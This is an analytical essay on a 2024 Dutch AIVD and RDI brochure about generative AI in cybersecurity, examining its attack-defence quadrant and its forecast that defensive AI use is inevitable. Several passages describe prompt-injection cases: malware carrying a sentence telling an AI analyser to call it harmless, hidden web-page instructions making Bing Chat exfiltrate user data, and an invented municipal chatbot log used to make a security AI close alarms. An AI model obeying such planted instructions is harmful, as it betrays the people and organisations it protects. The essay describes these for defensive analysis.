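# The Dutch AIVD and RDI report on generative AI in cybersecurity, and its claim that defensive use is inevitable

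## The report, its authors and the terms it uses

*Generatieve AI* is a short Dutch government brochure by the AIVD, the intelligence and security service, and the RDI, the state inspectorate for digital infrastructure. It is about the effect of generative AI on cybersecurity, and its full title translates as "Generative AI: a transformative impact on cybersecurity". Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images or program code. Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against attack.

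AIVD and RDI conclude that the effect of generative AI is so different in kind that current approaches to cybersecurity cannot cope with it, and that organisations need a new approach. They also predict that the use of generative AI for defence "onvermijdelijk zal worden" ("will become inevitable") because generative AI for attack is developing rapidly, but they give no date. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported that the two bodies had concluded that organisations must use generative AI for their security. AIVD and RDI predicted only that defenders will end up using it, and warned in the next paragraph that the risk of unpredictable behaviour rises as an AI system receives more freedom to act.

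The brochure is dated September 2024 on its last page. The address of RDI's web page for it includes the date 11 October 2024, and the trade magazine Computable reported on 18 October that the report had been presented on Thursday, which was 17 October. It was not presented in August 2026, a date sometimes given for the report. There is no sign of a revised edition. In June 2026, the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) still cited the report at its 2024 address in a warning to companies about advanced AI, *Geavanceerde AI-modellen vergroten cyberrisico's voor ondernemingen* (2026).

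AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), issued on 24 September 2026, is a separate three-page statement with six other bodies, not including RDI. AIVD and RDI had also promised more detailed factsheets on the new risks. Two years later none is easy to find, although the subject has become central to Dutch policy. The subtitle of NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), the government's yearly assessment of cyber threats, is about the effect of AI on the threat.

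### Why an intelligence service and an inspectorate wrote together

AIVD gathers intelligence and also helps others protect themselves, which is why an intelligence service would write a brochure for people who run computer networks. *AI-systemen*, an AIVD brochure from February 2023, describes the bureau that helps protect digital systems, the Nationaal Bureau voor Verbindingsbeveiliging (NBV). The NBV tries to keep the Netherlands safe from foreign states and other persistent, skilled attackers. It advises central government, vital sectors such as energy, and businesses, and it considers itself unique in combining specialist security knowledge with the intelligence that AIVD collects.

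Much of that advice used to stay out of public view. According to CVD (2024), Bas Dunnebier said at a symposium on 27 May 2024 that AIVD had decided some years earlier to be more public. It wanted to warn public bodies and companies about a growing threat from states, several of which were trying to establish themselves in vital sectors. A public brochure on generative AI, published a few months later, is consistent with that decision.

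RDI approaches the subject from the perspective of organisations that have to keep services running. It supervises networks, the radio spectrum and vital connections. RDI's *Jaarplan 2024* (2024), its plan for the year of the report, described how growing dependence on digital infrastructure leaves society open to outages and disruption, including cyberattacks, and said that the traditional way of supervising sector by sector was no longer enough. RDI and other inspectorates also produce a joint overview of cybersecurity in vital processes, which RDI's *Samenhangend Inspectiebeeld cybersecurity vitale processen* (2024) presents to the minister of justice and security.

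AI was a newer and growing part of RDI's work. According to the Dutch government, RDI and the algorithm unit of the Dutch data protection authority together received 3.1 million euros in 2024, as part of a wider effort to strengthen supervision of AI before the European Union's AI Act took effect. RDI's inspector-general, Angeline van Dijk, told Computable that the inspectorate was about to open an AI laboratory, where staff would examine how algorithms work and how to build levels of security into them.

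AIVD and RDI explain briefly that they each have their own role in Dutch digital resilience, and that they pool their expertise to interpret new developments for the organisations they serve. The division seems sensible, since AIVD knows a good deal about attackers, and RDI about the networks attackers would like to disrupt and the rules AI suppliers will have to follow. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations with digital threats and incidents on the government's behalf, joined them for an earlier publication on AI in 2023 but not for this one. The report gives no reason for its absence.

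### A brochure without measurements

The report runs to 16 small pages, including covers and diagrams. AIVD and RDI first describe four properties of generative AI that they consider transformative. They then introduce the AI Cybersecurity Quadrant, a chart that sorts issues by whether they concern attack or defence and whether AI is the target or the means. They end by urging organisations to use the quadrant to map their own opportunities and risks, and to update that analysis regularly. They do not develop the new approach to cybersecurity much further.

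The report contains no measurements, and AIVD and RDI do not describe any real attacks or the results of any defender who tried generative AI. They name one AI system as an example, refer in a footnote to an older publication on the stages of a cyberattack, and mention a Stanford University finding on compliance with the AI Act without identifying the study. Everything else is expert judgement. AIVD may well have seen attacks that it could not discuss in public, but AIVD and RDI do not claim to draw on secret material, so readers have no reason to assume that they did.

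AIVD and RDI also sound more confident in some sentences than in others. They state without qualification that current approaches to cybersecurity are inadequate, but further down the same page they write that traditional security systems are "mogelijk" (possibly) no match for the more complex threats. The cautious claim is easier to support with a brochure like this one, but they made the unqualified claim a conclusion.

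### The basic terms, in one attack

An invented example shows how the terms of the debate are related. An accountancy office lets its staff log in from home through a small device at the edge of its network. The device's software mistakenly checks the password only if a login request includes a password field, so it accepts any request without that field. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker can use. A vulnerability exists even if nobody has noticed it.

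The manufacturer discovers the mistake and sends out a *patch*, a software change that removes the vulnerability. An attacker can compare the new software with the old, see which lines have changed and work out what was wrong with them. The attacker then writes an *exploit*, a working method of using the vulnerability. In this case it is a short program that sends login requests without the password field. The exploit works against the office until the office installs the patch, which could be the same evening or in a quiet week after the tax deadline.

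AFM warned in June 2026 that companies have less and less time to fix weak spots, because advanced AI models make it quicker to find and exploit them. Its first piece of advice was to install critical updates as soon as possible, preferably automatically.

A *security operations centre* is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. If an intruder used an exploit to break in at night and copy client files, its analysts would see a login without a password check, from an address that no employee uses, followed by an unusual amount of copying. They would cut the connection, isolate the file server and find out what had been taken. A large bank can afford such a team, while an accountancy office might hire one or ask its IT supplier to monitor its logs (the records that systems keep of what happens on them). AFM considers even basic logging and monitoring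 of that kind an important step for a smaller company.

Criminals and security teams have done this work without AI for decades, by hand and with ordinary software. Generative AI is relevant because so much of the work is reading and writing code and text. AIVD and RDI define it as a form of AI that can generate new content, and they find it special because it can create as well as analyse. CERT-EU's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, written as guidance for European Union institutions, adds that this ability comes from patterns a model has learned from vast datasets. An attacker could give such a model both versions of the device's software, ask what changed, and request a program that exploits the difference. An analyst could give the same model the night's logs and ask what the intruder did.

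Security teams already used an older kind of AI, which sorts its input without producing anything new. One example is a program that has learned to separate harmful files from harmless ones, and AIVD mentioned AI-based detection of malware (harmful software) in its brochure of February 2023. The report's forecast is about generative AI, so a company's ten years of using a trained spam filter is not evidence for the forecast, even though both kinds of technology are often called "AI".

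An *AI agent* is a generative AI system that splits a task into steps and carries them out with software tools. AIVD and RDI use the term *taakdeductie* for the degree to which a system can divide an assignment into subtasks. Their example is SWE-agent, an early system that lets a language model (an AI model that works with text and code) repair software by itself. They note that people often cannot fully trace afterwards how such a system divided up its task, or get it to divide the task the same way again. *Taking stock*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, reserves the term "agentic" for systems that people allow to make decisions on their own.

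At the accountancy office, an attacker's agent told to get in would identify the device, fetch the patch, write the exploit and try it. If the attempt failed, the agent would read the error message, change the program and try again, all without a person's involvement. A defender's agent might spot the strange login and cut the connection within seconds, long before an analyst had opened the log. It could cut the connection only if the office had given it the authority to do so. AIVD and RDI call this authority to act without a person's approval the *mandate*. The same mandate would also let the agent mistakenly lock out a partner working late from a hotel.

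### Where the thesis came from

AIVD and RDI present the report as a sequel and name two earlier publications. One is the brochure of February 2023, which appeared less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. Its scope is narrower, covering attacks on AI systems but not attackers' use of AI. In it, AIVD described five ways of attacking an AI system, including "poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, and set out five principles for developers to defend against them. The 2024 report keeps the brochure's idea that ordinary security measures are not enough for an AI system, because attackers have additional ways to get into it.

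The other publication is an expert blog that AIVD, RDI and NCSC wrote together in June 2023. Its title is a question about whether AI was a crucial moment in history or hype.

The forecast about defenders appears in a December 2023 letter from the Dutch Cyber Security Council, which advises the government. Cybersecurityraad (2023) wrote that society still recognised and understood too little of what AI meant for cybersecurity. It said attackers could use generative AI to scan networks for vulnerabilities automatically, making attacks easier and larger in scale. The consequences could be grave for vital infrastructure, especially where people acted too slowly to counter the threat. The council wrote that this could bring about a "transformative" change in which defenders came to depend on AI, generative or otherwise, to keep up with attackers. AIVD and RDI used the same adjective in the title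 of their report nine months later.

Huub Janssen, who works at RDI, gave a fuller version of the reasoning in *Generative AI* (Janssen, 2024), a set of slides for a cybersecurity summit in Milan on 29 February 2024. Janssen announced a "paradigm shift" in security and already showed the quadrant, with the same four fields as the report. On a slide headed "End of updates", Janssen argued that language models can write exploits and abuse vulnerabilities so quickly that updates are too slow, and that humans are too slow to act as well. Janssen concluded on another slide that AI for security must be able to act automatically, and noted that dependence on AI will grow and that an AI system might decide to shut down services.

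If updates stopped working as a defence, exploits would reach the accountancy office before the patch was in place, however conscientious the office was. In the slides, Janssen offered no evidence that this would happen and did not say what could replace updates. The slides also include a prediction that hardware would be a thousand times faster in two years. More than two years after the talk, updates were still a defence, and faster patching was at the top of AFM's advice.

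AIVD and RDI kept much of this material. Their report covers frequent risk analysis, the worry about what an AI system may do on its own and the dependence on models from outside Europe. It leaves out the end of updates, patching and the slowness of human defenders. Both the council's letter and Janssen's slides had used that slowness to explain why faster attacks create a need for AI in defence. The only reason the report gives for that need is the rapid development of generative AI on the attacking side. Yet its forecast is firmer than the council's. The council wrote that defenders *could* become dependent on AI, whereas AIVD and RDI wrote that its use *will* become inevitable.

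## Four ways generative AI enters cybersecurity

AIVD and RDI use a two-by-two grid, the AI Cybersecurity Quadrant, to cover matters as different as a cloned voice on the telephone and a language model that someone has tampered with. The upper row is for attack and the lower row for defence. In the left column, generative AI is the target that someone attacks or protects. In the right column, it is the tool someone uses to attack or protect something else.

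| | Generative AI is the target | Generative AI is the means |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Attacks on generative AI | Attacks with generative AI |
| **Defence** | Defence of generative AI | Defence with generative AI |

Attacks on generative AI are attempts to disrupt or mislead an AI system, for instance by influencing its training data. AIVD and RDI give the example of an inversion attack, in which the attacker tries to recover sensitive training data from a finished model. They also warn of backdoors, which let an attacker who knows the right input control what the model does. An organisation can hardly ever rule out a backdoor, because much of a model's supply chain lies outside the organisation and AI suppliers are often secretive about it.

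Attackers can use generative AI to make deepfakes, such as a fake voice or video of a chief executive ordering a payment, or a cloned voice that fools a voice-recognition system. They can also use it in familiar attacks, to personalise phishing mails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) in bulk with details from social media, search for vulnerabilities automatically and write malware more efficiently. AIVD and RDI add that an attacker can question a model about the specialised control systems of critical infrastructure, which normally take deep expertise to understand.

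Defending generative AI means protecting an AI system's algorithms, the data and tools it uses, and the infrastructure it runs on. AIVD and RDI consider this a larger area to protect than in other information systems. They write that an attacker who gains access to such a system suddenly holds a very powerful "Zwitsers zakmes" (Swiss army knife).

Defenders can use generative AI to detect threats and respond to them in real time, and to combine threat information from different sources. AIVD and RDI predict that this defensive use is inevitable, but much of their discussion of it covers drawbacks, including unpredictable behaviour, weak protection of sensitive data and the difficulty of leaving a supplier.

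### TNO's version

The Dutch research organisation TNO divided the field into the same four parts in a much longer study for the Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Verkenning van het raakvlak van cybersecurity en AI* (Brink, Gijsen and colleagues, 2024), dated 30 September 2024. TNO took inspiration from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which divided the field into only three parts. Technology's Legal Edge's *ENISA identifies gaps in approaches to the cybersecurity of AI* (2023) lists them as the cybersecurity of AI, AI that supports cybersecurity, and the malicious use of AI. The ENISA Advisory Group (2025) still used those three parts in June 2025.

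The extra part comes from splitting ENISA's "cybersecurity of AI" into attacks on AI systems and defences against them. This split adds fairly little. Brink and colleagues observe that the attacking and defending halves are largely opposites, since the defence exists to prevent the harm the attacks would do. They add that the match is incomplete, and it is weakest in the right-hand column, because a defender can often stop an attack made with AI without using AI.

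TNO's study is broader than the brochure because it covers every kind of AI. In one of its examples, a yellow sticky note on a stop sign prevents a car's camera system from recognising the sign. This example involves no generative AI, so an organisation that relies on number-plate cameras or face recognition would get more help from TNO's version than from the quadrant.

Brink and colleagues add a fifth group for problems that cybersecurity and AI share, but where neither field has much influence on the other. These problems are dependence on American suppliers, scarce expertise and high costs. AIVD and RDI discuss dependence on suppliers under defence with generative AI, which is an odd place for it because a company that uses a foreign model for customer service is just as dependent as one that uses it for security.

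Finally, TNO estimated how much each of the four parts affected the economy, national security and society's values, at the time and in the near future. Brink and colleagues found a clear public interest only in the use of AI for defence. The other three parts seemed to matter little so far, though the team warned that this could change very quickly. Because the parts differed so much, the team advised against a single policy for the whole field and preferred to add to existing policies on AI and cybersecurity. The estimates were qualitative, and the team said any such estimate would soon be out of date.

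### Cases that do not stay in one cell

Suppose an attacker hides a sentence in a piece of malware, telling any AI system that examines the file to report it as harmless. This is a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker places where an AI system will read it, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker is targeting the AI system that a security company uses to examine files, so this is an attack on generative AI. The company uses the same system to protect its customers, so it also belongs under defence with generative AI. The attacker's ultimate goal is to get into a customer's network, which may contain no AI.

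Brink and colleagues classify the evasion of AI malware detection as an attack on AI. They note that such attacks are often a way to conceal something else rather than a problem in themselves, and that they increase as more organisations use AI for security. Each new defensive use of generative AI is therefore likely to bring a new type of attack on it.

A defender's AI agent can also move from one of the four categories to another. For example, an agent authorised to lock suspicious accounts starts as a means of defence. It becomes a target when an attacker feeds it false instructions, and a means of attack if it obeys them and locks out the system administrators. The remark about the Swiss army knife fits this case well, but AIVD and RDI made it about AI systems in general and did not apply it to defensive ones.

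Brink and colleagues describe a similar case involving an ordinary assistant, in which researchers in 2023 got Microsoft's Bing Chat to work against its own user. With the user's permission, the chatbot could read other web pages open in the browser. Hidden instructions on one of those pages made it collect names, addresses and bank details and send them out in the web address of an image, without the user noticing. Microsoft has since taken measures against this. An organisation that uses the quadrant should therefore enter an AI system in every cell where it could end up, not only the one that matches its purpose.

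Searching for vulnerabilities causes a different difficulty, because an attacker and a defender can give the same model the same program code and receive the same list of flaws. The quadrant correctly puts the attacker's search under attacks with generative AI and the defender's under defence with it, but the distinction depends entirely on what each intends to do with the list. Brink and colleagues call this *dual-use* and say that it makes the effect on the public interest hard to judge in general terms. In a risk analysis, a better model therefore changes both cells at once. Whether the defender gains depends on who searches first and how quickly the defender can repair the flaws.

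Generative AI can cause harm without an attacker. AIVD and RDI write that not understanding how it works can have unintended consequences, and that this risk grows as organisations use it in more places. They list this risk under attacks on generative AI, although what they describe involves no attack. Brink and colleagues mention a real case in which sensitive internal data from Samsung accidentally ended up in ChatGPT, after which the company banned such tools. They discuss it under the cybersecurity of AI, as a matter of responsible use. They also note that AI failures can be a risk, although people do not usually count them as attacks on AI.

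The choice of cell matters because a filter against malicious instructions does not stop an employee from pasting a confidential document into a chatbot, or a chatbot from giving a resident the wrong appeal deadline. An organisation that follows the quadrant strictly could overlook such errors or prescribe the wrong remedy for them. A fifth heading for mistakes would solve this.

### An invented municipality fills in the quadrant

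A hypothetical Dutch municipality of 60,000 people has a chatbot on its website that answers questions about passports and waste collection. Residents who log in can also ask about the progress of their permit applications, so the chatbot has access to case files. The municipality has outsourced its security operations centre to a company that uses a generative AI system to read logs and sort alarms. The system is allowed to close an alarm by itself if it finds an innocent explanation.

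The municipality's security officer starts with attacks on generative AI and notes that someone might persuade the chatbot to reveal another resident's file. Under attacks with generative AI, the officer lists a phone call in which someone uses a building contractor's cloned voice to ask the finance department to send the next payment to a new account.

For defence of generative AI, the officer decides that the chatbot may open only the file of the resident who has logged in. The municipality will also record all conversations and send them to the security operations centre, so that somebody notices attempts at abuse. The company's AI system, which will read these records along with the other logs, counts as defence with generative AI.

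Because the security company's AI reads the recorded conversations, anyone with a browser can now send it whole sentences by typing them into the chatbot. An attacker might write that tonight's logins from a certain address are part of a planned test and that any alarm about them can be closed. The chatbot replies that it can only help with municipal matters, but the conversation is still recorded. If the security company's AI treats the message as true, it will close the alarm when the attacker logs in that night.

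Both decisions were sensible, and only their combination is dangerous. The chatbot's supplier may not know who reads the records, and the security company may not realise that strangers write part of them. The officer could ask the company to have a person confirm any decision to close an alarm about a login. That would make the attack much harder, but it would lose some of the speed the company bought the system for. The quadrant helped the officer list both AI systems, but it does not show connections between cells, so the officer would have to find this one without its help.

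The municipality cannot leave the matter to its contractors either. According to AFM's *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026), the management board of a financial firm remains responsible for the resilience of the security services it outsources. A municipality would be wise to assume that it has the same responsibility.

### What the quadrant leaves out

The best defence against the contractor's cloned voice is a rule that the finance department calls back on a number it already has before changing an account. This rule doesn't fit in the lower row, which covers only protecting AI and using AI to protect other things. Nor do patching, backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) when used against an attacker who uses AI. AIVD and RDI mention standard measures only as the basis for protecting AI systems.

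This gap matters for the report's larger argument because the chart places defence with generative AI directly below attacks with generative AI, so a reader could easily assume that the one is the natural answer to the other. The forecast that defensive use is inevitable raises the question of whether that assumption is right, and the chart's layout is not evidence for it.

A later American scheme avoids the problem. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft guideline from the standards institute NIST, distinguishes three tasks: "Secure" is protecting AI systems, "Defend" is using AI for defence, and "Thwart" is resisting attacks made with AI, by whatever means. The municipality's chatbot would come under Secure, since Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile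 for Artificial Intelligence* lists AI that handles first contacts with customers as an example of that task. The callback rule would come under Thwart. NIST draws the three tasks as overlapping circles, which suits the cases above better than four separate boxes.

The quadrant does not help the officer decide what to do first, either. A risk analysis normally weighs how likely an event is against how much harm it would do, then compares the cost of possible measures. AIVD and RDI do not estimate likelihood or harm, and they give no order of priority. The quadrant covers only the first step, in which an organisation lists what could go wrong, although Computable called it a model for risk analysis.

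Brink and colleagues found existing Dutch methods for assessing risks to national security, privacy and human rights of limited use for AI and cybersecurity. Some gave little guidance on quantifying risk, and others were poorly suited to events that were conceivable but had not yet happened. The harm also depends heavily on what an AI system is used for, so a single figure for all AI systems would mean little.

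NIST did try to set priorities. Its slides for the *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (April 2026) give each measure a separate priority rating under each of the three tasks. Managing identities and passwords, for example, has priority 1 under Secure and Thwart and priority 2 under Defend. NIST notes under Thwart that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Commenters on the draft wanted to know how NIST had arrived at such ratings, and NIST then put four options up for discussion, one of which was to drop the ratings.

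AIVD and RDI urge organisations to use the quadrant, and as a checklist it is still worth the small effort. An organisation that thinks only of phishing would see that it should look at its own chatbot too, and the categories are general enough to still apply when particular models are replaced. Many organisations can also use the results under the European NIS2 directive, which requires those it covers to analyse their cyber risks and take proportionate measures. But AIVD and RDI give no example of an organisation that has used the quadrant, so how much it helps in practice is unknown.

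They also do not say how often organisations should update the analysis. In the Milan slides, Janssen had called for "very frequent" risk analysis, also without giving an interval. A fixed date is a poor guide anyway. The municipality's problem began the day the chatbot's conversations started reaching the security company, and a review every January could have missed it for almost a year. It would be better to update the analysis whenever an AI system gets a new source of information, a wider mandate or a new supplier, and whenever a new model markedly changes what attackers can do.

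## What "inevitable" means and how the argument runs

AIVD and RDI write that the defensive use of generative AI will become inevitable. This could be a forecast that defenders will use it at some point, whether or not that is wise. It could also be a judgement that they cannot stay safe without it, or advice to start using it. One of these claims can hold without the others. For example, an inspector may predict that employees will read work email on their own phones and still wish they wouldn't, and a hospital may need an emergency generator and still fail to buy one.

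The wording mainly supports reading the claim as a forecast. The verb "voorzien" (foresee) expresses an expectation, and the sentence stands under a heading about dependence on generative AI and questions of sovereignty, an unlikely place to recommend a product. The reason AIVD and RDI give, the rapid development of generative AI for attack, does hint at necessity, since better attacks would push defenders towards AI only if they had trouble coping without it. But they write only that generative AI *can* offer a security team advantages if the team uses it sensibly and safely, not that an organisation without it will be defenceless. They give firm advice on the quadrant and the risk analysis, but not on defensive AI.

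Even Tweakers began its article with the forecast, correctly worded. The claim that generative AI "moet worden toegepast" (must be applied) came only in the next paragraph, illustrated with tasks such as monitoring network traffic and detecting threats, which AIVD and RDI had said generative AI can help with. A municipal security officer who reads "must" will look for a product to buy. A better first response to the forecast is to ask current suppliers whether they plan to add generative AI to their products and what it would be authorized to do.

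AFM used the report more cautiously, citing it for the point that AI brings both opportunities and risks. AFM itself advises companies to explore AI for recognising and prioritising vulnerabilities, starting in a controlled way and working with suppliers where possible.

AIVD's later conduct also fits reading "inevitable" as a forecast better than reading it as advice. In September 2026, AIVD and six other bodies issued a statement proposing three actions that board members can take immediately. Blik op Nieuws' *AI versnelt en vergroot de dreiging* lists them: put the basics in order, ask whether security is still at a suitable level, and take signals about AI seriously. None of them involves using AI for defence. This is only modest evidence of what AIVD meant two years earlier, because the statement addresses boards rather than the technicians who would choose such tools.

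### The argument in four steps

AIVD and RDI do not set out their reasoning step by step, but most of an argument is there:

1. Attackers gain quickly from generative AI.
2. Existing approaches to cybersecurity cannot absorb that gain.
3. Generative AI gives defenders a matching gain.
4. So defenders will use generative AI.

AIVD and RDI state the claim about attackers outright, and link only that claim to the forecast with a "because". The claim about existing approaches comes several pages earlier, where it supports their call for a new approach. There they also say that developments follow each other quickly and that technical expertise is lagging at almost all organisations. But a lack of expertise is a problem with people more than with methods, since an organisation could hire or train experts and keep the same approach.

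Large gains for attackers do not automatically defeat existing protections either. Van der Beek (2026) reports in *5 vragen over de opkomst van ai en cyberaanvallen* that Daniel Kapellmann Zafra of Google's threat intelligence group argued at the One Conference 2026 in The Hague that AI speeds up existing attack techniques more than it creates "supermalware". Existing protections may still stop these faster attacks. If a login also requires a code from the employee's phone, an attacker who guesses the password faster still needs that code.

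It is also unclear whether the existing approaches fail or organisations don't follow them. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that Richard Horne, head of the British National Cyber Security Centre, blames the gaps that AI exposes partly on a failure to put even basic protections in place. The Dutch NCSC warns that organisations may miss the core of the problem if they treat AI as a separate or new technical issue, according to Security.NL's *NCSC*. AIVD and RDI, by contrast, ask organisations to recognise a "nieuwe risicodomein" (new risk domain).

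The third premise is partly stated and partly assumed. AIVD and RDI consider four properties of generative AI transformative, and for three of them they describe an advantage for attackers and a similar one for defenders. Generative AI lets criminals carry out complex attacks that only states could manage before, and it can help organisations detect attacks. It lets attackers tailor an attack to its victim and defenders tailor their protection. A single attacker with few resources can do far more damage than before, while defenders can analyse threats and take measures more quickly. For the fourth property, autonomy, which is the ability to work with less human involvement, AIVD and RDI mention no advantage for defenders and warn of unexpected behaviour.

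The AIVD and RDI never say how much generative AI helps defenders. Most of their sentences about the benefit contain "can", and they describe automatic responses to attacks only as a possibility. The argument needs defenders to gain as much as attackers do, but the agencies only assume this. If generative AI helped defenders only a little, they might do better to spend the money on something else. The report offers no data for any of the premises.

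### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without further assumptions. Fast attacks require a fast defence, but generative AI is only one way to provide it. The accountancy office with the faulty login device could set the device to install patches automatically at night. A fixed rule could block every login from an unknown address until the employee confirmed it. An older kind of machine learning, trained on the office's normal traffic, could raise an alarm when someone copied all the client files at three in the morning.

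The Cyber Security Council's more recent advice leaves room for such alternatives, because the systems it gives as examples need not be generative. Security Delta's *Dutch Cyber Security Council calls for investment in AI and cybersecurity resilience* reports that the council wrote to the government on 19 March 2026. The council considered Dutch defences too weak against AI-driven attacks because of a lack of knowledge about AI. HCC's *AI als wapen bedreigt digitale veiligheid* reports that the council wanted the Netherlands and Europe to develop that knowledge themselves, and gave as examples automated systems that detect attacks faster and predict abuse.

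The argument that faster attackers will lead defenders to use generative AI is much more convincing for tasks that require reading something new, because the alternatives don't work there. Defenders cannot use fixed rules to work out what an unfamiliar program is for, or to review a hundred thousand lines of their company's own code for mistakes that nobody has described before. AIVD and RDI make the related point that protections built on known patterns may fall short against personalised attacks. But their forecast covers defensive use in general and does not single out the tasks for which it is most plausible.

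The argument also assumes that organisations adopt what they need, but Dutch experience gives little reason to think they do. According to NCTV, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, some Dutch organisations still lack basic measures after years of warnings and incidents. Some are late to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, even when the NCSC has warned them. Generative AI is harder to introduce than a patch, and AIVD and RDI themselves found that expertise lags almost everywhere.

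Competition between potential victims would be a stronger reason to expect adoption, though AIVD and RDI do not mention it. A criminal who wants money can choose among thousands of companies and will often take the easiest. Each company that improves its defence with AI makes the others relatively more attractive targets, which increases the pressure on them to do the same. This argument works less well for a ministry whose files a foreign state wants, because being better protected than others does not help if the attacker wants only those files.

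Defensive use may also spread for reasons unrelated to attackers. A supplier of email or monitoring software might add generative AI because customers like its summaries, or because a competitor already has it. After the next update, the accountancy office would be using generative AI for defence, perhaps without noticing. The forecast would then have come true, but not for the reason AIVD and RDI gave. Growing use of such products is therefore weak evidence for their argument. Stronger evidence would be that organisations adopted generative AI after an AI-assisted attack got past their older protections, or that organisations without it suffered more break-ins than similar ones with it.

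Finally, AIVD and RDI do not specify who will use generative AI. They predict use "op defensief gebied" (in the field of defence), which could mean use by a few large banks or by every organisation. If a few banks are enough, the forecast was true before they made it, because they write a few lines earlier that generative AI is already in use as a defensive tool. The claim is bold if they mean every organisation, because NCTV writes that small organisations cannot raise their resilience on their own, and considers suppliers, supervisors and other public bodies jointly responsible.

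The most useful reading, between these extremes, is that most organisations will come to rely on generative AI for their protection, often because a supplier runs it for them. That claim is substantial and plausible, but it has no date, so low use in any particular year cannot refute it.

### The balance between attack and defence

The premise that defenders gain as much as attackers belongs to an older debate about war. Scholars of international relations use the term *offence-defence balance* for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. One measure of it is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each euro the defender spends.

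In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens to the balance between attack and defense when both sides invest more. They modeled a conflict with a mathematical function that gives the attacker's chance of success based on how much each side invests. This is relevant to AI because a technology that makes existing work cheaper has much the same effect as a larger budget.

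Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea to simple models of an invasion over land and a cyberattack that exploits software vulnerabilities. In each model, increased investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low, and the defender once it is high enough.

A simplified version of the cyber case shows why. Suppose a program contains *n* vulnerabilities. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*. The defender, searching independently, finds each one with probability *d* and fixes the ones it finds. The attacker can use only the vulnerabilities the defender missed, so the expected number of usable ones is *n* × *a* × (1 − *d*). If both sides have the same probability *p* of finding each vulnerability, this becomes *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which rises until *p* reaches one half and then falls.

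When both sides search superficially, they seldom find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. As both search more thoroughly, their findings overlap more, until the defender has already repaired almost everything the attacker finds.

In practice, defenders repair in time only a share *r* of the vulnerabilities they find, so the expected number of usable ones is *n* × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*). The table gives the results for an invented program with 20 vulnerabilities.

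| Chance that each side finds a given vulnerability | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs 70% of what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 6.1 |

If the defender repairs everything, the attacker's advantage is temporary and almost disappears once both sides search very well. If the defender repairs only 70 per cent, the advantage remains, because both sides find nearly all the flaws and the attacker uses the ones the defender has not yet repaired. This defender would gain little from a better AI model for finding vulnerabilities and much more from quicker repairs.

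The calculation leaves out the new vulnerabilities that programmers introduce as they add code. It also leaves out that two sides using similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, so it matters more who finds them first. The model does not apply to phone calls that use a cloned voice, because there is no finite list of ways to fool an employee that a defender could work through and fix. Still, the early rise in the table is consistent with AFM's warning that AI may give attackers a lead in the short term.

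Andrew Lohn looked at cybersecurity more broadly in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lohn found no single answer to which side AI will favour. AI will help attackers in many ways and defenders in many others, and defenders can take steps to improve their odds.

Neither work supports the general claim that defenders gain as much as attackers. Defenders could gain more or less, depending on how thoroughly both sides already search for flaws and how many the defenders repair. A software company can search its own code before selling it, which gives it a head start over attackers. A municipality that buys the software usually cannot repair it and has to wait for a patch to install. If the company used AI to search its code, the municipality would benefit without using any itself. Generative AI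 could therefore greatly improve defence as a whole even if many defenders never used it.

### What NCTV and the minister said in 2026

The NCTV returned to the question in the government's yearly cyber assessment, published on 6 November 2026. It wrote that using AI to defend against hacks "mogelijk zelfs noodzakelijk wordt" (possibly even becomes necessary) if attacks become faster. The quote comes from a report by the news agency ANP, carried by Nieuws.nl as *NCTV waarschuwt* (2026).

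This is a different claim from the 2024 forecast rather than a more cautious version of it. AIVD and RDI predicted what defenders will do, whereas NCTV considered what they may need. Organisations could need AI without adopting it, or adopt it unnecessarily. NCTV also referred to AI in general, so an older kind of machine learning might meet the need. With its condition about speed, NCTV returned to the Cyber Security Council's 2023 concern about slow human reactions, which AIVD and RDI had left out.

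According to Blik op Nieuws' *NCTV* (2026), NCTV says the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its abuse has already fallen to a few hours, when it could previously be days. NCTV still wrote "possibly", and it called for good patch management, backups, and round-the-clock logging, monitoring and detection. Smaller organisations may first need AI for round-the-clock monitoring, since few of them can pay analysts to work every night.

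On the day the assessment appeared, ANP asked the justice minister, David van Weel, whether protection against cyberattacks was still possible now that AI makes vulnerabilities easier to exploit. Nieuws.nl reports that Van Weel thought so, because AI also helps defenders find those vulnerabilities. His answer includes the premise that AI helps defenders, but only with this one task. He did not say that organisations must use AI or that they inevitably will.

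Van Weel's answer is reasonable, but it covers only finding vulnerabilities, not repairing them. The defender in the table who finds 99 per cent of the flaws and repairs 70 per cent of those still leaves the attacker with about six flaws. The same day, NCTV said that organisations must drastically cut the time they take to patch.

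## What attackers gain from generative AI

In September 2024, the AIVD and RDI offered no evidence that attackers gain quickly from generative AI. A good deal of evidence has appeared since, but its quality varies.

Laboratory tests provide the most detailed evidence, because the testers describe the conditions and count successes and failures. Reports of real attacks show that attackers have used AI, but they cover only attacks that someone noticed and decided to publish. Dutch officials have also published assessments without their data. These may rest on secret intelligence, which would make them well informed, but outsiders cannot check them.

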